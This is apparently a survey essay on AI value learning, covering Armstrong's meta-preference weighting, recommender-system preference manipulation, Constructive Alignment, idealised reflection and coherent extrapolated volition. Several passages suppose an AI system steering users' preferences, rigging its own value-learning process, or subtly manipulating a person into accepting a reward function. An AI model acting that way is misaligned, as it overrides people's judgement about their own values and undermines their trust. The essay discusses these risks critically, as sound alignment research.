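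| Option | R_b, R_s | Weights 40, 60 | Weights 40, 10 | Weights 10, 60 | Weights 25, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1, 0 | **40** | **40** | 10 | 25 |
| Sundays | 0.5, 0.9 | **74** | 29 | 59 | **66.5** |
| Never | 0, 1 | 60 | 10 | **60** | 60 |

Now suppose she also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 50 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The weight on slimness falls from 60 to 10, so she should have bacon every day. If she accepted it with a weight of 80, the weight on slimness would stop at 0 rather than go negative, since she doesn't want to be fat either.

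A meta-preference such as "short-term wants are less important" counts against another value instead of a reward. If it has a weight of 30 and all of that comes off her liking for bacon, the liking falls to 10, and never eating bacon beats Sundays by 60 to 59. The 2018 method instead puts all her values in every possible order, adjusts each one only by those that come before it, and averages the results. In half of the orders the meta-preference comes after the liking for bacon and takes nothing off, so the average weight on bacon is 25 and Sundays still win. The 2019 version works down from the higher meta-preferences to the lower ones, so it could take off the full 30.

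Her values are the same in both cases, but the order in which the method handles them changes her diet. Armstrong would probably not mind, since both diets are adequate. He says small changes in the method should never lead to disaster, and if they did, he would conclude that the whole approach had gone wrong.

### Values a person has not formed yet

Liposuction would let this person eat bacon every day and stay slim. She has never thought about it, so "I want to avoid liposuction" has a weight of 0, and the first description she hears may settle her view. Armstrong's answer in 2018 was to estimate the view she would come to hold. The system considers possible futures in which she does form a view and the AI has not steered her towards it, and it uses the average weight

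W(v) = sum over h of p(h) × w̄(v, h).

Here h is one of those futures, p(h) is its probability, and w̄(v, h) is the average weight she gives v over that future, with nearer days counting for more. At the discount Armstrong suggests, a day two years away counts about half as much as today.

With the original weights, liposuction and daily bacon together score 40 + 60 − W, while the best option without surgery scores 74, so the assistant should favour liposuction if W is below 26. If she would settle on a weight of 20 in 70% of the futures and 0 in the rest, W is 14 and the assistant should favour liposuction. An assistant that could choose how the surgery is first described to her might be able to push W above or below 26.

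The futures can be hypothetical, or even impossible. Suppose she wants to be slim because she thinks it will make her happier. The system can imagine her slim but no happier, and happier but no slimmer, and estimate how she would react to each. If slimness alone doesn't appeal to her, the system should give weight to happiness instead. This is an attractive way to correct a person's mistake by her own standards.

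The same calculation can also count against a person's ideals. Armstrong describes someone who sees himself as disciplined and is determined to become slim. The AI predicts that he will find the effort unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his weaknesses, so it gives little weight to his preference for slimness now. Likewise, if the AI predicts that a smoker who wants to quit will fail, it gives less weight to her wish to quit. Someone who thinks meta-preferences should decide ought to be uncomfortable with that.

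This approach also depends on which futures count as unsteered, a definition that Armstrong calls vitally important but leaves open. In 2019 he replaced the long futures with short hypothetical questions, which people can answer without a lengthy description that might sway them. This gives the AI less chance to steer a person, but also makes her less likely to discover that she was wrong.

Some questions may have no good answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong imagines people bred to want very strongly to be slaves, although they don't particularly enjoy it. Our objections to slavery depend on the slaves being unwilling, so they give little guidance here. In 2019 he advised avoiding futures in which our moral categories stop working. He later called this kind of breakdown "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares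 it to physicists giving up the ether and having to carry their old results over into a new framework.

### Values that judge each other

Armstrong doesn't let a value endorse itself, since it could then raise its own weight. But two values can still form a loop in which each affects the other's weight. A reader of the 2018 post suggested working out endorsements level by level and seeing what they converge to as the number of levels grows, but noted that they might never converge.

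A small example, built on that comment, shows why. A woman's mother tells her to think for herself. Let a be the strength of "I should do what my mother says" and b the strength of "I should think for myself". The first value endorses the second, and the second disapproves of the first. At each step, the new a is therefore −b and the new b is a. If both start at 1, the pair (a, b) goes

(1, 1) → (−1, 1) → (−1, −1) → (1, −1) → (1, 1),

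and then round again for ever. Whoever decides when to stop decides whether she should listen to her mother.

One remedy is to let each value keep a base weight of 1 and to count endorsements at half strength. Then a = 1 − b/2 and b = 1 + a/2, and the process settles at a = 0.4 and b = 1.2. Half strength is a choice, though, and at quarter strength a would be about 0.71 and b about 1.18. Armstrong's averaging over orders, with endorsements at full strength, gives 0.5 and 1.5. Thinking for herself gets more weight in all three cases, so the choice often won't matter, but it would if her respect for her mother had to compete with another value with a weight of 0.6.

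People also dislike being told what they want, so someone may reject an AI system's account of her reward function simply because a machine produced it. In 2018 Armstrong wasn't sure this was much of a problem, since a person who would object equally to every answer gives no reason to change the answer. In 2019 he suggested involving her in constructing the reward function, and added that designers who were confident the result was safe might want the AI to manipulate her subtly into accepting it. A reader replied that the person would trust the AI less if she found out. Manipulation would also defeat the purpose, because the AI would be overriding her judgement about her own values to make her accept its summary of them.

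### Recommender systems

Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply the view to recommender systems in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A recommender can change its users while learning about them, and can predict them better by making them more predictable. Other researchers had proposed penalising a recommender for moving users' tastes away from where random recommendations would have taken them. Ashton and Franklin object that people sometimes welcome the change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. The penalty would discourage a recommender from helping, and could leave the user with an unwanted dislike.

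They distinguish this from a guilty pleasure. A woman may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, yet not want to lose the pleasure in future. So a recommender would need information about both what she thinks of a preference and how she wants it to develop.

They propose that before showing a user something it predicts will change her, the recommender should ask whether she is comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn people about what they are going to see. It could also tell her what it has inferred about her tastes. If she said she didn't really like 1970s musicals, it would treat the ones she had watched as an anomaly.

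Ashton and Franklin present no experiment, but they make a good case that a recommender can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences. This doesn't mean that a recommender without that knowledge must manipulate people. A system that left everyone's tastes alone wouldn't need it, though such a system couldn't help the mushroom hater. In practice, leaving tastes alone may not be possible, because a recommender has to show people something.

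To ask a person for consent, the recommender would need to predict its effect on her well enough to warn her. Ashton and Franklin concede that it could also change her meta-preferences first and then get her consent. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what she wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

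### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of controlling how AI systems influence a person's developing preferences, which it divides into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system estimates the person's well-being over a period and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. The name is a little misleading, because they chose the constraints themselves without asking users. They present the five as one possible set.

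*Inner coherence* limits how much the layers of her preferences conflict. The system measures their disagreement at each time, and the sum over time must stay below a tolerance. Kanwal and Tran hope this will bring practical goals back into line with deeper commitments. But the measures of disagreement they suggest are symmetrical. A smoker who wants to quit can reduce the conflict by losing either her taste for cigarettes or her wish to quit, and either change satisfies the constraint equally well.

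*Reflective endorsement* requires that she should not be too dissatisfied when she looks back. If τ is everything that happened and θ_T is the state of her preferences at the end, the condition is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where D is her dissatisfaction and ε is the tolerance. The trouble is that the system has helped to produce θ_T. Final Alice, for example, endorses what her assistant did to her. Her layers may agree better than before, too. The assistant can therefore pass both tests because it changed her.

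Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring endorsement over a longer window instead. If the window included Alice's preferences at the start, her original objections would count. The longer window might also prevent some good changes, such as when a boy hates his piano lessons and is later grateful for them.

*Bounded influence* gives more protection. It compares her expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limits the distance between them at each step and in total. The total is the sum of the distances at every step, so a distance of 1 that lasts for 50 weeks adds 50 to the total, while a distance of 10 that lasts for a week adds only 10. A small, lasting and welcome change can therefore count for more than a large, brief one. The method also compares only averages, so if preferences are points on a scale, a system that was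 equally likely to push her in either direction could appear to have no influence.

The remaining constraints forbid the system from increasing the factual errors that shape her preferences and require it to protect her future options when it is unsure what she wants. Alice's assistant might have broken the first of these if it had soothed her with false claims about her health. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the framework, and they leave the baseline, the tolerances and most of the measurements to later work.

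### Why should a wish about a wish count for more?

The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is still a desire. If a smoker is torn between wanting to smoke and wanting to abstain, it isn't obvious why another desire should settle the conflict just because it is about the first two. She might not care much about her second-order desires either. Frankfurt had said that a person can identify "decisively" with one of her desires, so that no further question arises. But then it is her decision, not her second-order desire, that settles the conflict, and we still need to know why the decision has authority. Watson's own answer was that judging something to be good differs in kind from merely wanting it.

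Armstrong can reply that his method gives no special authority to higher-level preferences. A vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. A wish to want fewer cigarettes reduces the weight on smoking because the wish is about how much to want cigarettes, and the size of the reduction depends on how strongly the person holds that wish.

This answers Watson's question, but it leaves the problem of comparing strengths. The method has to put a craving and a quiet resolution on the same scale from 0 to 100. The craving will often score higher if the method measures how insistent each one feels, but the resolution probably will if it measures what she would say when calm. The method therefore needs an exchange rate between them, just as R(μ) needs a value for μ. Armstrong wants to use the person's own mental exchange rate, but she may not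 have one. The claim that the method needs no outside moral theory is only roughly true, because its designers still have to choose how to measure strength, how much endorsements count and what the default rules are. Armstrong is open about this, and says he writes such choices down so that other people can see them.

Sometimes the lower-level feeling is the better guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed his society's belief that this is theft, so he disapproves of his own sympathy and thinks he will go to hell for acting on it. He sets out to turn Jim in and finds that he can't. Philosophers have discussed the case since the 1970s because Huck acts well against his own judgement. An assistant that let his meta-preferences decide would help him become someone who could turn Jim in.

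Armstrong's weights give some protection to feelings like Huck's sympathy for Jim. In his example, a weak meta-preference need not overrule empathy for an enemy. But suppose Huck's sympathy has a weight of 60 and his sense of duty to Jim's owner has a weight of 30. A disapproval of 40 would reduce the sympathy to 20, and duty would outweigh it, even though the disapproval was weaker than the original sympathy. A better reply is that Huck's disapproval depends on false beliefs about Jim, and Armstrong's method removes preferences that depend on factual mistakes. This reply works only to the extent that Huck's error is factual. Armstrong accepts that a person with evil values will get an evil reward function, but Huck's problem is different because he already has the better values and disapproves of them.

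### What lies beneath a conscious wish

Kaj Sotala doubts that Armstrong is looking for values in the right place. He borrows Sarah Constantin's comparison of the mind to a role-playing game, in which a player designs a character and acts through it. In Sotala's account, the player is the brain's learning machinery, and the character is a person's conscious feelings, tastes and ideals. A woman may want to be more generous because her brain has learned that people admire generosity. Her meta-preference is then a strategy for winning admiration, and she may lose it if it stops working.

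Armstrong took a 1950 survey as a sign that people's values are underdefined. In it, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States, but 73% agreed if they had first answered a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Sotala thinks that the respondents' deeper values stayed the same, and that the order of the questions led them to consider different information and choose a different strategy.

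He also imagines someone who believes she wants as much cheesecake as possible because part of her brain has linked cheesecake with feeling safe. An AI fills the world with cheesecake, and she still doesn't feel safe.

In principle, Armstrong's 2018 method can handle this case by using hypotheticals in which she has the cheesecake without the safety, and the safety without the cheesecake, and then moving the weight to safety. The short questions of 2019 might not reveal the mistake, because she may notice it only after living with the cheesecake for a while. Here, protecting people from being steered conflicts with letting them learn from experience.

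One reader replied to Sotala that he saw himself as the character, so he didn't particularly care what the player wanted. Sotala's argument gives a reason to trust conscious meta-preferences less, but he found no good alternative to them. The learning machinery may have values that are even less definite than conscious ones, or nothing worth calling values. If it only works to avoid bad feelings, that could be achieved by interfering with the feelings directly.

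### Too many parts, and the wrong people's advice

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner sympathizes with the agenda's aim but doubts its design. Image recognition researchers spent years building in features by hand, but the approach that eventually worked used larger models, more computing power and few hand-built features. Steiner suspects that Armstrong's categories and rules will be superseded in the same way. He compares the agenda to drawing up plans for a dam before learning how steel and water behave.

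Nobody knows how to make an AI describe people at the right level of detail. A system built only to predict people will tend to describe them in more detail than they use themselves. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that recorded her wish as a list of facts about her organs would try to stop her.

Steiner also criticizes meta-preferences themselves, writing that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". Someone may say that the simplest moral principle should always win without having pictured what it would do. Steiner says that if he doesn't trust an AI to begin with, more steps of meta-reasoning make him trust it less.

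Armstrong's method partly answers this. It counts a person's strong wish that nobody should kill everyone along with her love of simplicity, and that wish pushes the result away from such an outcome. Armstrong also argues that any AI system that shapes most of the future will have to solve these problems in some form, whether or not anyone writes the solutions down. Steiner could agree and still expect a large model to find better solutions than a person writing out a list.

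Wei Dai worries that the method could do harm even if it worked, because he thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences. A system that built these into a permanent reward function would lock in people's errors before they could notice them. Dai is also unsure whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, people whose meta-preferences lead to different values can't all be right, and a future built from those values could miss most of what matters. He concludes that people may need "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning outside guidance on how to reason about values.

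Armstrong replied that such truths were very unlikely, but that he would defer to anyone who made a compelling case for them. Where a person's meta-preferences were terrible, he would give more weight to her ordinary preferences. That would help Huck, but it gives up much of what made the view attractive, because someone other than the person now needs a standard for judging which meta-preferences are terrible.

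Dai raised a different problem about people with good meta-preferences. He suggested that the philosopher William MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To respect that wish, an AI would have to learn to do philosophy well, or simulate MacAskill until he had finished. Armstrong expected that his system would more likely produce something that MacAskill could see the point of but would find rather ad hoc. MacAskill might reasonably object that the result only summarized his existing views, when he had wanted more time to think.

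## The view that what people would want on reflection should decide

MacAskill's wish for more time to think suggests that a value learner could aim instead at a person's *idealised values*, meaning what she would value after a specified process of improved reflection. Her present wants, and her opinions about those wants, would then only be evidence of her idealised values, and either could be mistaken.

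Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a simple example in 2004. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He thinks the diamond is in box A, so he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Most people in Fred's position would rather be given box B.

People also seem to make mistakes about what to value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, long drawn to this view and now one of its critics, describes a woman who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. He also describes a man who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. The man knows that the money could save several lives, but he hasn't pictured what that means, and if he did he would give the money away. Both would probably thank an adviser who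 followed their better judgement.

The view also handles the case of Huckleberry Finn more easily than the appeal to meta-preferences does. A better-informed Huck would probably stop disapproving of his own sympathy, so nobody else would have to judge his meta-preferences terrible. It also explains why people bother to think about their values. If someone's current values were the standard, she could be wrong about how to satisfy them but not about whether to have them.

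### From ideal advisers to extrapolated humanity

Philosophers call these "ideal-adviser" theories, and they disagree about what the adviser does. In 1979 Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. If a smoker often pictured lung disease clearly and still wanted to smoke, Brandt would count the desire as rational. In 1986 Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. This avoids an awkward result when the two selves have different needs. If the actual woman is lost, her informed self knows the way and wouldn't want a map for herself, but would want the lost woman to have one.

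In 1989, David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. His theory therefore still bases value on meta-preferences, but on the ones a person would have after imagining the thing this fully.

Full information is hard to imagine. To compare life as a nun with life as an actress, an adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But years in either life might leave her unable to enjoy the other. If she lived both in turn, her verdict might depend on which came first.

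Yudkowsky applied the idea to everyone at once in "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal for the goal of a very powerful AI system. The system predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The full definition, reproduced in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that people would have grown up further together, and that the system should extrapolate their wishes in the way they would want. According to a short summary, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the system repeats this prediction for humanity as a whole and looks for the desires that converge.

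Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how well the prediction had gone. *Spread* is how much the outcome varies. If Alice becomes a vegan in half of the predictions and a devoted cook of roast meats in the other half, the spread is large. *Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Madrid, and Madrid to Rome. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it, so the distance is short. It is much longer in another of Yudkowsky's examples, which imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want in the code of a friendly AI, because a Fred who could answer that would have little in common with the original.

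By including these measures, Yudkowsky in effect admits that the extrapolation may not settle on one answer, or may settle on one that nobody alive can recognise. He proposed that the system act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and do less as spread and muddle increase. This caution is sensible, but it gives less protection against a result with little spread and no muddle but great distance.

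Agreement may also be hard to reach. *CEV* argues that people's judgements about practical situations are more alike than their distant ideals. Asking what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be relies on those ideals, so more extrapolation makes agreement harder. The post suggests finding what humanity agrees on first and extrapolating afterwards. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic difficulty that we have no theory of what kind of thing can become wise. For example, a program that predicts someone's social media posts very accurately might be no wiser after running for a thousand years.

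### Stopping when nobody wants to change

Any process of reflection needs a *stopping rule*, a condition for when it is finished. The obvious rule is to stop when the person no longer wants to change. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018) that rules like this are dangerous because they are local, meaning that they depend only on the situation at the end and not on where the person started or how she got there.

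His examples include "lotus-eaters", who live in a drowsy pleasure they don't want to leave. He also imagines people who run as software and, under pressure to be efficient, delete more and more of themselves until nobody is left to object. Both groups have stopped wanting to change. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* applies the point to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases no longer conflict. She stops reflecting when she feels no urge to revise anything, but a mistake in how she started could produce the same feeling.

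One reader objected that stability isn't what makes these futures bad, since a future that alternated between them would be no better. That is true, but Armstrong only needs to claim that stability is poor evidence that things have gone well.

Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game. Two players each start at 1,000,000 and take turns changing their numbers, within the range 0 to 1,000,000, until neither wants to. Each then gets their number in euros, and a player whose number is strictly lower than the other's gets two euros more. In his telling, one player drops to 999,999 to get 1,000,001 euros. The other drops to 999,998, and they continue until one is at 1 and the other at 0. Together they receive 3 euros, when they could have had two million.

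The payoffs don't quite produce this. After the opening move, the other player gets 1,000,000 by staying where he is. Dropping to 999,998 would also give him 1,000,000, so he has no reason to move. *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* describes a similar game that does work. Here both players get the *lower* of the two amounts named, and whoever named the higher amount pays the other £0.02. If they start at £1,000,000 and move in turn, the game begins like this:

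| Move | Player 1 names | Player 2 names | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 |
| Player 1 drops | £999,999.99 | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.01 | £999,999.97 |
| Player 2 drops | £999,999.99 | £999,999.98 | £999,999.96 | £1,000,000.00 |
| Player 1 drops | £999,999.97 | £999,999.98 | £999,999.99 | £999,999.95 |

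Player 1 gains a penny from the opening move, and after that each player gains three pence by undercutting the other. About a hundred million moves later, both name £0.00 and neither can do better by changing. Every move benefited the player who made it, but each player has lost a million pounds overall. The loss grows without limit as the starting figure rises.

A person thinking about her values has no rival undercutting her, so the game is only an analogy. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, had already told a story with a single character, a version of himself who can rewrite his own motives:

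1. He is mildly altruistic and wants to value other people more.
2. He becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals.
3. He can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he values all sentient creatures equally.
4. He finds sentience poorly defined and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Viruses blur the line between living and non-living, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
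6. He concludes that there is beauty in everything, and values everything.
7. He is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. Each self chose the next, but he sees no reason why the original should accept the seventh self's values. He points out that torture could also give him new values, and those would have no authority over him. He imagines a critic replying that this path differs from torture because he would follow it willingly. He answers that, now he knows where it leads, he no longer wants to follow it.

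Readers looked for the step where the story goes wrong. One thought the fifth self makes a plain error that someone getting cleverer should notice, since "value everything worthwhile" only means "value what is valuable". Another thought the first step was already wrong, because "more altruism" is something people feel they ought to say and is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Yudkowsky joked that he would show the story to the AI as an example of what not to do. The AI would then ask him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it.

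Lukas Gloor, who has written at length about moral reflection, was reminded of a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same argument would lead to rights for women. If people can reject a conclusion just because it seems absurd to them now, this man keeps his prejudices. Armstrong's story is good evidence that a series of willing steps can end badly, but it gives us no way to tell a bad ending from one that only looks bad to us.

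### Tying reflection to its starting point

Armstrong offers three remedies. One is to penalise the process for ending far from the person's initial values. Those values aren't well defined, but he thinks we can still tell that some values are further from them than others. An agent that wants only paperclips is very far from us, one that wants only money is quite far, and a world where recognisable people do recognisable things is much closer.

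Another remedy is to remove the AI system's power to steer the process by which it learns what to value. This would prevent *rigging*, where the system steers that process toward values that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong calls this a partial measure because values can still drift when nobody is steering them.

The remaining remedy is to restrict the methods, for example by banning coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts this would work. Someone would have to define coercion and relaxed conversation, and anyone who could do that would already be close to solving the original problem. The restrictions might also be too weak. People can't easily change each other's core values by chatting, but a far more capable AI might be able to. In his own work, he relies mostly on the penalty and on removing the power to steer.

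The penalty needs a measure of distance. In the comments on his post, Armstrong suggests

d(U,V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

U and V are two reward functions. E_U(U) is the expected score on U when an agent that maximises U is in charge, and E_V(U) is the expected score on U when an agent that maximises V is in charge instead. The distance is E_U(U) − E_V(U), which is how much the expected score on U falls when the second agent replaces the first.

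For example, a woman is deciding where to live. Let U be her values now, V her values after a year of reflection, and W her values after two years.

| | Stay at home | Move to a nearby town | Move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (now) | **10** | 9 | 0 |
| V (after one year) | 5 | **10** | 9 |
| W (after two years) | 0 | 4 | **10** |

By her present values she should stay, which scores 10. After a year she would choose the nearby town, which scores 9 by her present values, so d(U,V) is 1. The distance in the other direction, d(V,U), is 10 − 5 = 5. As Armstrong notes, the measure isn't symmetrical.

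He also notes that it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route can't be longer than a detour. In the example, d(V,W) is 10 − 9 = 1, so she loses only 1 in each year of reflection by the standards she had when that year began. But d(U,W) is 10. A safeguard that compared each version of her with the one before would allow both changes because each is small. Some readers of the 2013 story proposed safeguards of this kind. One would have required each self to persuade an earlier one before going further. Another would have limited the process to two or three steps, but two are enough to cause the problem here. To catch it, the penalty has to be measured from her original values.

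The measure has other weaknesses. Doubling all the scores in U would double the distance, so someone has to choose a scale, as they had to choose μ. The distance also depends on which options are available. If moving abroad were impossible, the nearby town would score highest under W, and d(U,W) would be only 1.

Kaj Sotala objected that values could move far from where they started without becoming bad. He imagined values as points in a space with a hundred dimensions. He cares a great deal about ten of those dimensions, such as wanting less intense suffering, and doesn't mind what happens on the other ninety. He values nature, literature, democracy and the human species, but he would be content for his descendants to replace them all with something incomprehensible, as long as those descendants were happy and suffered little. Armstrong replied that Sotala then values these things only for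 himself, so descendants without them would not be far from his values. Sotala answered that this depends on how one measures distance, and Armstrong offered his formula.

The formula handles Sotala's case, since changes that don't lower U add nothing to the distance. But it does so by making "far" mean "bad according to U", and a defender of reflection will say that U itself may be mistaken. The penalty would have restrained both the altruist who wanted to protect the rocks and the man in the eighteenth century.

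### Why this process and not another?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies consulting an improved version of a person about what is valuable for her. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a watch with a flat battery may be wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, no reading could be wrong, and we would have no such reason to check the battery. Someone who believes that value exists independently of our attitudes can similarly say that better-informed people judge it more accurately. This justification isn't available to someone who believes that a person's attitudes create what is valuable for her, who therefore needs another reason for not using the attitudes she already has.

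The philosopher David Sobel replied that such people do have a reason of their own for preferring informed desires. Roughly, a person who wants something under a false description doesn't want the thing as it really is. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's point works well for Fred, who wants a diamond and would get an empty box, but it helps less with someone who knows all the facts and is torn between two things she wants.

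Carlsmith suspects that idealisation gets some of its appeal from cases like Fred's, where the person already has a clear aim and has only mistaken the means. If a machine's goal were written in its memory, we could make the machine cleverer and check that the goal was still there. But a person's values are hard to separate from her beliefs, moods and habits. Idealisation is supposed to determine what her values are, so she can't test it by checking whether it has preserved them.

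To show how far reflection could change someone's values, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns are probably not conscious, and they compute something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. The closest comparison Galaxy Joe can offer is happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe is inclined to create a world of happy puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or his values have simply become alien.

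The same doubt arises in a smaller case, where an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would convert him too. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He would call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. A rule that idealised selves must have full information seems to require him to read it.

Knowing all the facts would also leave much about a person's values undecided. *Value systematization* describes how people revise their values by trading simplicity against keeping the values they have. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, accept many strange conclusions for the sake of a simple theory, and other people think that is too many. Facts about the world don't determine how many a person should accept. Carlsmith adds that learning the same facts in a different order might lead a person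 to different values.

The person could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about everything else, and Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies to her opinions about procedures too. She could also choose badly, since some people would happily pick a procedure that locked in their beliefs early and never corrected them.

Letting a person's idealised self choose the procedure for idealising her is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. It also isn't enough for the improved self to approve of how she was improved, since Final Alice approved of what her assistant had done to her. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years set the standard, she can always ask why it shouldn't be a hundred.

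Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. Hardly any of his plausible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so they can agree on ruling some things out even if they disagree about galaxies of mirrors. He treats these selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to resemble the villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this account, people partly create their values by choosing, and they aren't bound by what they would choose in other conditions.

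This is a problem for a value learner because it can't infer a choice that a person hasn't made. If it picks a reflection procedure for her, and different procedures would give her clearly different values, it has reached a preference divergence point.

### Conservative and open-minded reflection

Gloor distinguishes the environment in which someone reflects from the strategy she follows there. In a generous environment, she might have unlimited time, an AI assistant and the chance to run experiments. Her strategy covers which questions she asks, what she tries and when she stops.

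A person with a *conservative* strategy protects some convictions from the start and uses reflection to fill in the rest. For example, she might be certain that she wants to reduce suffering and uncertain only about which animals can suffer. A person with an *open-minded* strategy learns as much as she can before committing to anything. Most people fall between these extremes, and Gloor thinks either extreme is a mistake for nearly everyone.

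Open-minded reflection suits people who don't yet know what the options are, and the history of moral change suggests that we are often in that position. But they have to settle on something eventually. If there is one correct answer, they can commit when they see it. Otherwise, Gloor argues, nothing marks the right moment to commit. They may keep facing difficult judgement calls however much they learn, and if they never commit, their values may remain undefined.

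Armstrong's penalty in effect gives everyone a fairly conservative strategy, while coherent extrapolated volition gives them a more open-minded one. An AI system could avoid imposing either by asking people which they want, but it would then rely on their meta-preferences, which may also be mistaken.

### Would reflection converge?

The choice of procedure would matter much less if nearly every sensible procedure led to the same values. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai lists possibilities that he can't rule out. The most optimistic is that there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and act on them. Another is that they discover these facts but are only partly moved by them, so their values mix shared morality with private tastes. Perhaps there are no such facts, but each person's reflection still leads to one set of values.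 Or the values she reaches may depend on whether she drank coffee before she began, or on which philosophical argument she met first.

People might agree after reflection, because they share much of their psychology and many moral disputes depend partly on factual errors that reflection could remove. The main reason for doubt is David Hume's view that we can learn from facts how to achieve our ends but not which ends to have. If Hume is right, two people who disagree about ultimate ends could learn every fact and still disagree. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 story raised the practical worry that an AI system would have to select which facts to present, because no human brain can hold them all. She might care more about other people after a hundred heartwarming stories and less after a hundred stories of cruelty.

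In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't expect most people to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to follow it. If there is no moral truth, people who start from different values have little reason to arrive at the same ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial agreement, in which a minority aims at what is right and trades with everyone else, though threats or a concentration of power could spoil these bargains.

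A moral realist, who believes that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, has the most direct answer to Armstrong. If reflection leads to the truth, a large change in our values is no objection to it, because the size of the change shows how wrong we were. A realist can also answer Enoch, because improved judges are better at finding moral truths that already exist.

The realist still has to show that people who agree have found the truth. They might all have made the same error or been persuaded by the same irresistible bad argument. Armstrong suggested looking at how many end states the reflection process has. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand end states, he said, moral realism would be false, but the process would also be flawed, because it would shape the result more than people's initial values did. A reader asked why that would be a flaw,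 since a good search often leads from many starting points to a few good answers. We can't learn which end state is right by counting them.

Armstrong's own test is that the values we end up with should look at least acceptable to us now, perhaps with some oddities. He argues that moral realists who are confident that the truth is good should let him add a tie to our current values, since it would then change little. But many realists expect the truth to shock us, as the abolition of slavery would have shocked many slave owners. On their view, the tie could do great harm, because it would be strongest where we most need to change.

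Someone unsure whether realism is true might bet that reflection converges. If it does, she gains by following it, and if it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good and she loses nothing. Gloor replies that this works only for people who don't yet have firm values. Someone already sure that she wants to prevent suffering could lose something if a procedure she barely understood persuaded her to care about mirrors instead.

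## The view that preferences actually held should decide

The main attraction of aiming at preferences that people actually hold at some point in time is that developers can check predictions about them. If Alice's assistant predicts that she will ask for a burger for dinner on Friday, its developers can see on Friday whether it was right. They can't check a prediction about what she would want after a thousand years of thought, because nobody will ever be able to ask her then.

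The view also spares designers the hard decisions of how much a wish about a wish should count and which procedure to use for improving her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach a person's "true" preferences. A system would have to know exactly how her mistakes distort what she says and does, or someone would have to put her in a condition where she made no mistakes. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal judge of this kind would have to be omniscient.

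The preferences that remain still mix values with other influences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as the ratings she would currently give each possible event, as estimated by the best available learning technique. Such a technique can't separate her values from her hunger or her false beliefs, so they group all of these together in their model, and they doubt that anyone can separate them all.

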